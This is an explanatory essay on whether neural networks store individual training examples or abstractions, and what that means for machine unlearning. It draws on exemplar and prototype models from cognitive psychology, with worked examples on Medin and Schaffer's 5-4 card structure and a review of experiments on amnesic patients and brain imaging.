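# Do neural networks store examples or abstractions, and what does the answer mean for unlearning?

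## What does it mean for a network to store examples or abstractions?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, which a computer tunes on examples until the function gives useful outputs. Neural networks recognize faces, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tuning leaves some trace of the examples in the settings, but it is hard to say what kind. The network may hold records of particular examples, only what many examples have in common, or some mixture of the two. Standard descriptions lean towards common features. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes modern deep learning, the technique behind today's general-purpose AI, as a way for models to learn complex relationships and abstract features from very large datasets.

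Psychologists have argued since the 1970s over whether a person who recognizes a bird compares it with birds they remember or with a general idea of a bird. The same question matters in practice for neural networks, because companies and regulators sometimes want a trained network to lose part of what it learned. How to do that depends on whether the network stores examples or abstractions.

### How training works

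A network consists of simple units in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical setting called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, transforms the total slightly and passes the result to the next layer. If the input is the pixel values of a photograph, the output might be the probability that the photograph shows a bird. The weights usually start at random, so the output is useless at first.

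Training fixes this with examples whose correct answers are known. The computer runs a photograph through the network, compares the output with the correct label and calculates a loss, a number that grows with the error. Calculus then gives the slope for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

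new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.001, the weight goes down by 0.002. The cycle then repeats many times, each time with the next photograph (in practice, the next small batch). Language models are trained the same way on text, where the correct answer is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a trained model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon".

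Each photograph changes the weights a little, and every other photograph changes the same weights, so this procedure doesn't store any example separately. A file on a disk occupies particular 1s and 0s, which someone can find and erase without affecting other files. A trained network is closer to a running total. Someone who knows only that ten numbers add up to 50 can't tell what the fourth one was. This comparison exaggerates, because a network has billions of totals instead of one, and a particular example may leave enough of a mark on them for someone to work it out. Cognitive scientists call this kind of storage distributed representation. *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning* (2020) defines it as many units sharing in the meaning of each concept, with each unit taking part in many concepts.

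Size also rules out a simple archive of the training data. Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, once described the image generator Stable Diffusion as 100 terabytes of pictures, 2 billion of them, compressed into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is about 50,000 bytes per picture in the training data and one or two bytes per picture in the model. Two bytes can't hold a picture, but that figure is an average, and a network could use far more on a few pictures and almost nothing on the rest. Lemley and Cooper, who quote Mostaque, add that even the people who build models typically don't know which information a model retains, or where, because this is still an open scientific problem.

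### Learning what counts as a bird

Suppose a person or machine learns what a bird is from a thousand labeled photographs. Most show robins, sparrows and gulls, and one shows a penguin.

The learner might store exemplars, which are records of particular cases. It would then sort a new animal by how closely it resembles the animals on record. A second penguin would cause no difficulty, because the learner would have a record of the first.

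Alternatively, the learner might reduce the photographs to a prototype, a single summary of the category such as its average or most typical member. The prototype would be a composite bird that is smallish, has wings and can fly. It takes little storage and works well for recognizing a thrush, but a penguin differs so much from it that the learner may not classify the penguin as a bird.

The learner might instead arrive at a rule, a condition on a few features that decides membership regardless of the others. Under the rule "it has feathers", a penguin counts as a bird and a bat does not. A learner using the composite might well have counted the bat as a bird, because it is also small, has wings and flies.

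Prototypes and rules are two kinds of abstraction, meaning anything learned that summarizes many cases and does not depend on any one of them. Removing one robin from the thousand photographs shows how they differ from exemplars. The exemplar learner loses one record, the composite shifts by about a thousandth of the distance between that robin and the average bird, and the feather rule does not change.

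Memorization and generalization are a different pair of ideas, which describe what a learner can do without specifying how. Generalization is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data, such as a robin in somebody else's garden. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, call it the key capability that makes a model useful. Training does not guarantee generalization, because it only lowers the error on the training examples. Sometimes that error keeps falling while the error on new examples rises, which engineers call overfitting. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, therefore reserve the word "learning" for lowering the error across the whole range of cases from which the examples came.

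Memorization is what a model can do with a training example only because that example was in its training data. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman turned this into a measurement. Train the network many times with the example and many times without it, and take the difference:

memorization score = chance of a correct answer with the example in training − chance of a correct answer with it left out

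If networks label the lone penguin "bird" 95% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise, its score is the difference, 0.65. An ordinary robin might be labeled "bird" 99% of the time either way, for a score of zero. Triantafillou and colleagues give a more extreme case, a picture of a cat mislabeled "chair". A network can reproduce that label if it trained on that picture, but nothing else in the training data would lead it to call the cat a chair.

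Whether a network memorizes or generalizes does not settle whether it stores exemplars or abstractions. An exemplar learner can generalize well, since it sorts unfamiliar birds by comparing them with familiar ones. It can also keep an exact record of each of 400 robins while every robin has a memorization score close to zero, because the other 399 would have produced the right answer anyway. A high score for the penguin does not show that the network ever compares new animals with that penguin.

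A network can also both memorize and generalize. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* uses the penguin to explain why this might help: a network that memorizes penguins as an exception doesn't have to distort its general concept of a bird to fit them.

### Three meanings of "store"

Much of the public argument about what models store has taken place in court. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) observe in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that both sides in copyright suits simplify the technology. The companies say that a model contains nothing but "statistical correlations", while the plaintiffs cite research in which models reproduced their training text. Judges have also disagreed. In 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court found that Stable Diffusion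 was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The two cases involved different models, works and laws, so both rulings may be right. But some of the wider disagreement arises because asking what a model "stores" combines three separate questions.

Researchers usually test what someone can recover from a model's weights by extraction. They give the model a prompt, often the opening of a passage, and check whether it produces the rest. Lemley and Cooper treat a successful extraction as evidence that the weights encode the passage. A failed one proves much less, because the weights can encode a passage that never appears in the output. The model only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a separate procedure picks one, often partly at random, so "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. Commercial chatbots may also filter out certain outputs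 before a user sees them.

A network may hold information from its training data as a record of one case or a summary of many. This is separate from whether the information sits in one place. A network could spread the exact words of a poem over millions of weights, and it could in principle store an average of many birds in a handful. People often confuse form with location when they argue that a model holds only general patterns because its weights are nothing like a database. The form may also differ across the training data. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, after the image format that saves space by discarding detail. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the comparison but add that some parts of the JPEG are much less blurry than others.

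*What does the network use when it answers?* A network might store a near-perfect record of the penguin photograph but still recognize other penguins by their beaks and feathers, without using that record. Similarly, a person can remember one particular robin vividly and never think of it when identifying other birds. So showing that information can be recovered from a network doesn't show that the network uses it for a given answer. To test that, researchers have to change or remove the information and see whether the answer changes.

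Keeping the questions separate helps with a dispute that otherwise looks deadlocked. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue that extracting a work from a model does not show that the model holds a copy. They give the example of an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key, which contains all the information in the readable file but arguably is not a copy of it. They liken extraction to restoring a deleted file with specialist tools, or to reconstructing a picture from a scan of the viewer's brain. In each case the investigator uses a good deal of prior knowledge. For example, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* using prompts taken from the book.

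Lemley and Cooper answer that the brain-scan comparison fails because a separate system turns the scan into a picture, whereas in extraction the model under study produces the text itself, and a properly designed test rules out the prompt as the source. They seem right about recoverability, and Haviv and colleagues concede most of the point, calling it uncontroversial that a trained model encodes information about its training data. Their objection is about the form that information takes and what the law should count as a copy. Extraction alone cannot settle either question.

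### Why the form of storage might matter for unlearning

Unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose data, knowledge or abilities. The early motive was privacy. European data protection law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and many researchers, though not all lawyers, think that right covers models trained on the data. Copyright owners also want their works removed from models. For AI safety, the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge that helps people build biological or chemical weapons. Developers could delete the material from the training data and train a new model from scratch, but this is often too expensive for large models, so researchers look for ways to change the existing model's weights. Some want to undo the effect of particular examples, and others want to remove a whole subject, wherever the model learned it.

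If the unwanted material resembles a list of facts, a developer may be able to remove one without affecting the others. A private phone number that a model learned from a single web page might be such a fact. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it deals with specific, identifiable pieces of data.

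Dangerous knowledge may not consist of separate items that can be deleted. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, even though every lesson in it is harmless. Removing all of high-school chemistry would remove far more than the dangerous knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty inside the network, where hazardous and benign science share vocabulary, reasoning and weights, so changes aimed at the hazardous part also harm the benign part.

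Some abilities are even more general. An image model's ability to detect edges, the boundaries between objects, may draw on many different training pictures, from birds to buildings. Triantafillou and colleagues define removing a concept by comparison with a model that never trained on any example of it. They exclude edge detection from this definition because there may be no natural set of examples to leave out of training.

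## How do the exemplar and prototype models work, and where do they disagree?

A learner who remembers a thousand individual birds (the exemplar model) and one who remembers a single composite bird (the prototype model) would both call a new robin a bird. To find cases where their answers differ, psychologists wrote each model as a formula that gives the probability of each answer. The formulas are simple enough to work out by hand.

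### The context model

The classic exemplar model comes from Medin and Schaffer's *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978). They used cards with simple drawings that varied in four features, each with two values, and wrote each card as four digits. Let the digits stand for color (1 for red, 0 for blue), shape (1 for triangle, 0 for circle), size (1 for large, 0 for small) and number (1 for one figure, 0 for two). Then 1110 is two large red triangles, and 1010 is two large red circles.

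The learner stores each training card with its category, A or B. To sort a card, the model first works out how similar it is to every card in memory. Each feature on which two cards differ contributes a number between 0 and 1, each feature on which they agree contributes 1, and the model multiplies the four numbers. If every mismatch counts as 0.2, then 1010 and 1110, which differ only in shape, have a similarity of 0.2. Cards that differ on three features have a similarity of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The model then compares totals:

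chance of answering A = total similarity to the stored A cards ÷ total similarity to all stored cards

Multiplication makes close matches count for much more than moderate ones. Suppose a category has two members. If a new card differs from one of them on a single feature and from the other on three, its total similarity is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208. If it differs from both on two features, the total is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, although the average number of mismatches is the same. Medin and Schaffer also liked multiplication because it lets one important difference outweigh many similarities, as when people don't classify a mannequin as a person even though it resembles one in most respects.

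The model can describe people even if they don't do this arithmetic. Suppose seeing a card brings one stored card to mind, with a chance proportional to how similar the two are, and the person repeats the stored card's label. The chance of giving each label is then exactly the one in the formula.

The records can also be incomplete. Someone who suspects that red cards belong in A may store little about shape. Medin and Schaffer represent this by raising the number for a shape mismatch towards 1, which makes triangles and circles almost interchangeable.

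### The generalized context model

Many features, such as the length of a beak, have more than two values. In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to cover them by treating each item as a point in a space and similarity as something that fades with distance. This generalized context model has become the standard exemplar model. In the notation of Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, the distance between a new item i and a stored item j is

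d(i, j) = c × (w₁|xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁| + w₂|xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂| + …)

and their similarity is

s(i, j) = e^(−d(i, j))

Here xᵢ₁ is the value of item i on the first feature, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The attention weights w₁, w₂ and so on say how much each feature counts, and they add up to 1. The sensitivity c stretches or shrinks all distances together. The constant e is about 2.718, so similarity is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The choice rule is the one from the context model:

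P(A | i) = Σ s(i, a) ÷ [Σ s(i, a) + Σ s(i, b)]

P(A | i) is the chance of answering A when shown item i, and Σ adds up the similarities over all stored A items a and all stored B items b. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky also multiplies each similarity by how often the stored item appeared in training, so frequent items count for more.

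For the cards, the new formula gives the same results as the old one, because adding distances in an exponent is the same as multiplying similarities. With four equal attention weights of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 6.44, each mismatch adds 1.61 to the distance and so multiplies similarity by e^(−1.61), or 0.2. Changing the weights changes how much each feature matters. A mismatch in shape multiplies similarity by 0.04 if shape takes half the attention, and has no effect if shape takes none.

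Nosofsky adds up distances this way for features that people can easily attend to separately, such as shape and size. For features that blend together in perception, the model uses straight-line distance.

### The prototype model

A prototype model can use the same formulas with only one stored point per category:

P(A | i) = s(i, prototype of A) ÷ [s(i, prototype of A) + s(i, prototype of B)]

*Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* computes similarity to a prototype with the same exponential formula, attention weights and sensitivity. Smith and Minda use a simpler version that measures similarity as the share of features that match the prototype, weighted by attention. They also add a guessing rate, since beginners often guess.

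The prototype can be the average of the category's members or the most common value of each feature. Medin and Schaffer prefer the most common value for a feature like color, because people who have seen red and blue items do not act as if they had seen purple ones.

With two prototypes, each feature multiplies or divides the odds of an answer by a fixed factor, whatever the other features are. If the prototypes are 1111 for A and 0000 for B, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, then every 1 on a card multiplies the odds of answering A by five and every 0 divides them by five. For 1110, the odds are 5 × 5 × 5 ÷ 5, or 25 to 1.

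This is a serious restriction. Suppose category A consists of red triangles and blue circles, and category B of red circles and blue triangles. Both categories have the same average, half red and half triangular, so a model that compares averages can only guess. The context model gives a red triangle a similarity of 1 to its own stored record, 0.04 to the blue circle, and 0.2 to each of the two B items, so it has a 0.72 chance of classifying the triangle correctly.

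### Nine cards that separate the models

A test that the prototype model cannot pass is not a very fair comparison. For their second experiment Medin and Schaffer therefore designed a set of categories that both models can handle but on which they make different predictions. Psychologists call it the 5-4 structure, after the number of training cards in each category:

- Category A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
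- Category B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

No single feature determines a card's category, but 1s are more common in A and 0s in B. A learner who ignores the second digit, shape, can sort all nine cards correctly by choosing A when at least two of the other three digits are 1s and B otherwise.

Take the card 1010. In category A it matches itself exactly, differs from 1110 and 1011 on one feature each, and differs from 1101 and 0111 on three. In category B it differs from 1100, 0110 and 0000 on two features and from 0001 on three. With 0.2 for each mismatch, the totals are:

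similarity to A = 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.008 + 0.008 = 1.416

similarity to B = 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.008 + 0.04 = 0.128

The exemplar model therefore answers A with a chance of 1.416 ÷ 1.544, or 0.92.

The card 1110 looks like a better member of A, because it has one more of the category's typical features. But its neighbors are less helpful:

similarity to A = 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 1.32

similarity to B = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.0016 + 0.008 = 0.4096

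The chance of answering A for 1110 is 1.32 ÷ 1.7296, or only 0.76. Two B cards, 1100 and 0110, differ from 1110 on a single feature, which makes B a more likely answer. Every B card differs from 1010 on at least two features.

The prototype model ignores those neighbors. The card 1110 differs from 1111 on one feature and from 0000 on three, so its chance of being called A is 0.2 ÷ 0.208, or 0.96. The card 1010 lies halfway between the prototypes, so its chance is 0.50. The prototype model therefore ranks 1110 above 1010, the reverse of the exemplar model's order.

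The same arithmetic gives predictions for all nine training cards and for 1111, the prototype of A, which is not among them:

| Card | Correct category | Exemplar model: chance correct | Prototype model: chance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 1010 | A | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 1011 | A | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1101 | A | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0111 | A | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 1100 | B | 0.70 | 0.50 |
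| 0110 | B | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0001 | B | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0000 | B | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 1111 (new) | A | 0.90 | over 0.99 |

The exact numbers depend on some choices. The value of 0.2 is realistic, since the values that best fitted the errors of Medin and Schaffer's volunteers ran from 0.14 to 0.18. The B prototype is less certain, because two B cards show triangles and two show circles, so it could equally be 0100 or 0000. Both cards get 0.83 if it is 0100, or if the learner ignores shape. If the prototypes are averages, 1110 gets 0.80 and 1010 gets 0.74. The gap varies a lot, but none of these versions puts 1010 ahead, because the two cards differ only in shape and a triangle never counts against A.

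The structure has a weakness as a test of learning in general. Two different cards from the same category share an average of 1.94 out of four features, and two cards from opposite categories share 1.65. Because cards in the same category are only slightly more alike, there is little for a summary to capture, and nine cards are few enough to memorize. *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* makes this criticism and suggests that the structure may itself encourage people to memorize. The 5-4 cards can show which model describes a learner on this task, but the same learner might behave differently with a thousand birds.

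### Between one summary and every case

A learner could store several summaries per category instead of keeping only one summary or a record of every case. For birds, it could store one composite for songbirds, another for seabirds and a third for penguins. It could then recognize a penguin as a bird by comparing it with the penguin composite instead of an average robin.

In *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms use a model that has the prototype and exemplar models as its two extremes. It divides each category into groups, replaces each group with its average and applies the exemplar formulas to the averages. One group per category gives the prototype model, and one group per card gives the exemplar model. The five A cards can be grouped in 52 ways and the four B cards in 15, so the 5-4 structure allows 52 × 15 = 780 models.

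A model that stores averages of small groups of examples lies between the prototype and exemplar models, but its predictions do not always fall between theirs. Suppose the learner splits A into 1110 with 1010 and 1011, and 1101 with 0111, and splits B into 1100 with 0110, and 0001 with 0000. With the same factor of 0.2 per mismatch, the card 1010 has a 0.86 chance of being called A, between the prototype model's 0.74 and the exemplar model's 0.92. But 1110 has only a 0.54 chance, lower than in either of those models, because it is as close to the average of 1100 and 0110 as to the average of its own group.

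SUSTAIN, a model that Bradley Love, Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, uses the learner's mistakes to set the number of groups, or clusters. It starts with one cluster and adds another when its existing clusters lead to a wrong answer. A robin and a sparrow might share a cluster, while a penguin that the learner had mistaken for another kind of animal would start a new one. If the learner got every new case wrong, SUSTAIN would end up with a cluster for each, much like an exemplar model.

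Mixture models reach a similar result through probability. They treat a category as one or more clouds of points, each with a center, a spread and a share of the members. To find the chance that the category produces a given item, the model multiplies each cloud's share by the chance that the cloud produces the item, then adds the results. A model with a single cloud works like a prototype model, and one with a narrow cloud around every training case works like an exemplar model. *Cobweb* (2024) studies a model that arranges what it learns in a hierarchy, from broad concepts down to individual cases, and finds that it can show both exemplar-like and prototype-like learning.

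Exemplar and prototype models therefore differ partly in how many summaries a learner keeps and how many cases each summary covers. Rules fit less neatly on this scale because they depend on which features count, but the exemplar model can imitate them through its attention weights. If it puts all its attention weight on color in the 5-4 structure, it classifies every red card as A with probability 0.80 and every blue card as B with probability 0.75, regardless of the other features. Its answers then follow a one-feature rule, although it still stores all nine cards.

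### When stored cases look like a prototype

Early support for the prototype model came from experiments in which people learned a category from distorted versions of a pattern. They could often classify the original pattern, which they had never seen, about as well as the versions they had studied. This seemed to show that they had extracted the original and stored it.

The exemplar model makes the same prediction. In the table, it gives the unseen card 1111 a 0.90 chance of being called A, higher than for three of the five A cards in its memory. Although 1111 is not stored, four A cards differ from it on only one feature, while every B card differs on at least two. A prototype usually has many close neighbors in its own category and few in any other. Medin and Schaffer note that nearly all models predict good performance on prototypes, so experimenters have to take special measures to tell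 the models apart.

People also tend to forget the cards they studied faster than they lose the ability to classify the prototype. This pattern doesn't require a separate, durable summary. Medin and Schaffer reproduce it with a model that never stores the prototype, by letting mismatches count for less as memories blur. In the 5-4 structure, suppose the number for a mismatch rises from 0.1 to 0.4 over a week. The chance of a correct answer falls from 0.97 to 0.78 for the studied card 1010, but only from 0.95 to 0.81 for the unseen prototype, 1111.

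In an experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, people learned which of two clubs various individuals belonged to. When they later classified individuals, they were most confident about the clubs' prototypes, which they had never seen. When asked whom they had seen before, they were most confident about certain frequently shown members. Other researchers inferred that people store both instances and more abstract information, but Nosofsky showed that a single set of records can produce both results. His model classifies someone by their similarity to one club relative to the other, which gives 0.87 for a prototype and 0.78 for a frequent member. It judges familiarity by adding up similarity to everything in memory, which gives 14.9 for the frequent member and 5.5 for the prototype.

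A system that stores only individual records can still produce a prototype. The psychologist Douglas Hintzman built a model called MINERVA 2, which stores every experience separately and which he presents as the exemplar approach taken to its logical extreme. A cue activates all the records at once, with those most similar to the cue activated most strongly, and the model returns a blend of them. Averaging the five A cards in the 5-4 structure gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, which rounds to the prototype, 1111. Someone who saw only the output might reasonably think that the system had stored 1111.

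Psychologists call this kind of overlap mimicry. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that a single exemplar model can produce a wide variety of results that others had explained with rules, prototypes or several learning systems, if attention and sensitivity change with the task. *Abstraction and Generalization* compared six models on artificial and natural categories, and likewise found that an exemplar model with an adapted sensitivity did well on categories that call for different amounts of abstraction.

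When sensitivity is low, each mismatch lowers similarity only slightly, so even distant records have a strong influence. A card's total similarity to a category then depends almost entirely on its average number of mismatches with the members. For features with two values, that average is exactly the card's distance from the average member. For example, 1110 differs from the five A cards on 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2 features, an average of 1.4. Its distance from the average A card is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6, which is also 1.4. So an exemplar model with very low sensitivity ranks items much as a prototype model does, even though it keeps every record.

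This affects even the pair of cards that Medin and Schaffer chose to separate the models. If a mismatch counts as 0.9 instead of 0.2, the exemplar model gives 1110 a 0.576 chance of being called A and 1010 a 0.574 chance, so it ranks them in the same order as the prototype model. The order switches at about 0.84. A learner who finds 1110 easier might therefore be using either a prototype or exemplars with broad similarity. A learner who finds 1010 easier is not relying on a single prototype per category. Adding a memory bonus for studied cards to the prototype model wouldn't explain that result, because both cards would get the bonus. But that learner doesn't necessarily store every card, since the model with two clusters per category also favors 1010.

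## What did the experiments on people settle?

Experiments since the 1960s have ruled out the idea that people rely on a single prototype for every category, but they haven't shown that people rely only on exemplars. Which model describes people better depends on the categories they learn, how they practice and how fast they have to answer. Several results looked decisive until someone found another explanation, and anyone running similar tests on a neural network can learn from those mistakes.

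### Classifying patterns nobody had seen

Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the classic experiment with dot patterns in 1968. In the usual version of the task, a researcher places nine dots at random to make a prototype, then moves the dots to make distorted copies. Small movements give "low distortions", which look much like the prototype, and large movements give "high distortions". People learn to sort distorted copies of several prototypes without seeing the prototypes themselves.

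Posner and Keele's volunteers later found the unseen prototypes easier to classify than other patterns from the same categories. Volunteers who had memorized more varied patterns were also better at classifying highly distorted new ones. Posner and Keele concluded in their abstract (reprinted by Psychology Software Tools) that people abstract information about the prototype very efficiently. They couldn't tell whether people do this during learning or only when the prototype first appears in the test. The second possibility is close to how an exemplar model works.

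Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, describes how later experiments extended the design. People might learn three categories containing 3, 6 and 9 patterns respectively. Once they can sort all 18, they take a test that mixes those patterns with the prototypes, new distortions and unrelated random patterns. Of the new patterns, they do best on the prototypes and worst on the highly distorted ones. They also do better on new patterns from the larger categories.

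Some experiments, such as a 1970 study by Posner and Keele, add a delay of up to several weeks between training and testing. Right after training, people commonly do clearly better on the patterns they studied than on the prototypes. After a long delay, they do about equally well on both or better on the prototypes. An exemplar model with blurred records can explain this change.

Studied patterns keep an advantage over new patterns at the same distance from the prototype, even after a delay. Hintzman points out that this advantage doesn't prove people still have records of the studied patterns, because a learner's average depends on which patterns were studied. Suppose robins weigh 80 grams on average, and a learner studies three that weigh 80, 84 and 88 grams. The learner's average is 84 grams, and the studied robins lie 2.7 grams from it on average. Three new robins of 80, 76 and 72 grams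 are as far from the true average as the studied ones, but they lie 8 grams from the learner's average. A learner who kept only that average would therefore still do better on the studied robins.

### Thirty sets of results from nine cards

Medin and Schaffer's 5-4 cards were a sharper test. Their volunteers made fewer errors on 1010 than on 1110, which the exemplar model predicts and a single prototype per category cannot explain. Other researchers reused the 5-4 structure for two decades with different drawings and instructions, and experiments with it supplied much of the evidence for the exemplar model.

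In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), Smith and Minda reanalyzed 30 sets of results from eight articles. They argued that the exemplar model fitted better only because it reproduces people's advantage on the cards they trained on. It does this because each of those cards matches its own record perfectly. Other models fitted just as well once Smith and Minda gave them a way to reproduce that advantage. They also reported that the predicted advantage of 1010 over 1110 did not appear in the results overall.

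This weakens the case for exemplars, but it also undermines the pure prototype model, because a learner with a prototype and a separate memory of every training card is storing exemplars too. The remaining disagreement is whether the learner uses those memories to judge new cards or only to remember the right answers for old ones.

Nosofsky (2000), in *Exemplar representation without generalization*, replied that some of the 30 sets did not belong in the comparison. According to Vanpaemel and colleagues, he objected to six sets from a study in which people had trained on the individual features typical of each category, because this changed the structure they were learning. He also found that people told to use a prototype or a rule showed the same pattern on 1010 and 1110 as people in the standard task, so the instructions evidently didn't guarantee that people would use the strategy.

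Vanpaemel and colleagues then fitted all 780 of their models, from one average per category to one record per card, to each of the 30 sets. Every model had five adjustable numbers, so none could win merely by having more of them. They ranked the models from 1 (best) to 780 on each set and averaged the ranks:

| Results | Exemplar model: average rank | Prototype model: average rank |
|---|---|---|
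| All 30 sets | 83 | 252 |
| Nine sets that use the 5-4 structure properly and favor exemplars | 6 | 400 |
| Three sets with instructions to use a prototype or rule | 12 | 363 |
| Two sets from early in learning | 19 | 528 |
| Three sets with a deadline for each answer | 138 | 13 |

The exemplar model had the best average rank of all 780 models, but it came first on only two of the 30 sets. The prototype model never came first. Twenty-five models came first at least once, and most of them stored something between individual examples and a single prototype. So the exemplar model described people learning these cards well in general, but it was seldom the best description of a particular experiment. Under time pressure, the prototype model did better than the exemplar model, though this finding rests on only three sets of results.

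### Patients who could classify but not recognize

If people classify by consulting memories of particular cases, someone who can't remember the cases should classify badly. Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire tested this in 1993 with amnesic patients. They were looking for a dissociation, in which one ability is impaired while another stays intact.

Palmeri and Flanery (1999) describe the procedure in *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory*. For the classification test, people first looked at 40 high distortions of one prototype and pointed to the center dot of each. They learned only afterwards that the patterns formed a category. They then made 84 judgments about whether a pattern belonged to it: four on the prototype, 20 on low distortions, 20 on high distortions and 40 on random patterns. For the recognition test, they looked at five random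 patterns eight times each and later had to tell them apart from five new ones.

The patients classified 59.9% of the patterns correctly, which was not significantly different from the score of people with normal memory, but the patients were significantly worse at recognition. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people have a separate system for learning categories, which does not depend on conscious memory of the examples.

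Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, answered that a single exemplar memory can produce the same result. Their model gives the patients a lower sensitivity, which makes stored patterns harder to tell apart. A simplified example shows why this hurts recognition more than categorization. Suppose unrelated patterns differ on six features, while a new member of the category differs from each of the 40 stored members on only one. A person chooses between a category member and an unrelated pattern, then between an old pattern and a new one. In each case, the probability of choosing a pattern is proportional to its total similarity to everything in memory.

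If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the person gets both choices right more than 99.9% of the time. If memory is so blurred that each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.7, the person still gets the category choice right 86% of the time, but the recognition choice only 71%. The category member resembles all 40 records, so it doesn't matter much if the person confuses them. The old pattern exactly matches only one of its five records, and blurring makes that match stand out less.

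Nosofsky and Zaki also tested people with normal memory after a delay and got results much like the patients'. A later thesis, *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*, produced the same kind of dissociation by giving people less time to study. Neither a delay nor a shorter study time damages one memory system and spares another, so a dissociation can arise because poor memory lowers scores on one test more than on the other.

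The results of a patient known as E.P. were harder to explain with an exemplar model. E.P. classified 61.1% of the patterns correctly but did no better than chance at recognition. If the model's sensitivity is low enough to reduce recognition to chance, classification should fall to chance too.

Palmeri and Flanery suspected that the classification test didn't require any memory of the training. Half the test patterns resemble one another and the other half don't, so someone might discover the category during the test. Flanery tried this herself, with new patterns in each of ten sessions and no training, and classified 81.3% correctly, but she knew how the test worked. The more telling experiment used students who thought they had seen dot patterns flashed on a screen too briefly to notice, when in fact no patterns had appeared. The students could only guess at recognition, but they classified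 60.4% of the patterns correctly, almost the same as the amnesic patients and E.P.

They repeated the experiment with 88 students and a different set of patterns for each student. Students who had seen training patterns did not classify significantly better than those who hadn't. This is a problem for both explanations of the amnesia results. Knowlton and Squire credited the patients' scores to a separate category system, and Nosofsky and Zaki credited them to weak exemplar records, but people can get the same scores with no training and therefore no records. Palmeri and Flanery suggested making the nonmembers distortions of a second prototype. People could still notice two groups during the test, but they would need training to know which group belonged to the category.

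Other evidence suggests that patients with poor memory do learn something from training. In 2006 Andrea Bozoki, Murray Grossman and Edward Smith gave people with mild Alzheimer's disease a similar test using cartoon animals, and those who had trained beforehand did better than those who hadn't. But *Memory Processes in Classification Learning* found that amnesic patients who classified dot patterns normally were severely impaired at learning which of three Italian Renaissance artists had made each painting. Vague impressions may be enough to learn a category of similar dot patterns, while learning an artist's style may require remembering particular paintings.

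In *Journey to the Center of the Category* (2001), Smith and Minda made a different argument for prototypes. They measured how steeply people's acceptance of patterns fell with distance from the prototype. Acceptance should fall steeply if people compare each pattern with the prototype, and more gently if they compare it with training patterns scattered around the prototype, because even the prototype is some distance from all of those. People often showed the steep fall. However, Palmeri and Flanery's untrained students accepted 71% of the prototypes, 61% of the low distortions, 51% of the high distortions and 37% of the random patterns, so at least some of the slope can come from the test itself.

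### Looking for both kinds of memory in the brain

When two models predict the same answers, researchers can look for differences in brain activity. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which indicate roughly where the brain is active.

*Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, 2020) describes a 2013 study in which Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love compared the exemplar and prototype models with people's answers and brain activity. The two models described the answers about equally well, but activity in several brain areas followed the exemplar model's predictions, and no area followed the prototype model's. In a 2018 study, Bowman and Zeithamova found that activity followed the prototype model's predictions instead. The two studies used different categories, pictures and analyses, so it was unclear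 whether the volunteers had stored different things.

Bowman and colleagues therefore looked for both kinds of memory in one task. Volunteers learned two species of cartoon animal, Febbles and Badoons, which varied in eight features with two values each. The two prototypes had no features in common, and every animal in training differed from its species' prototype on two features. Volunteers viewed labeled animals and then took a short test, four times in all, before a longer final test. The analysis included 29 people.

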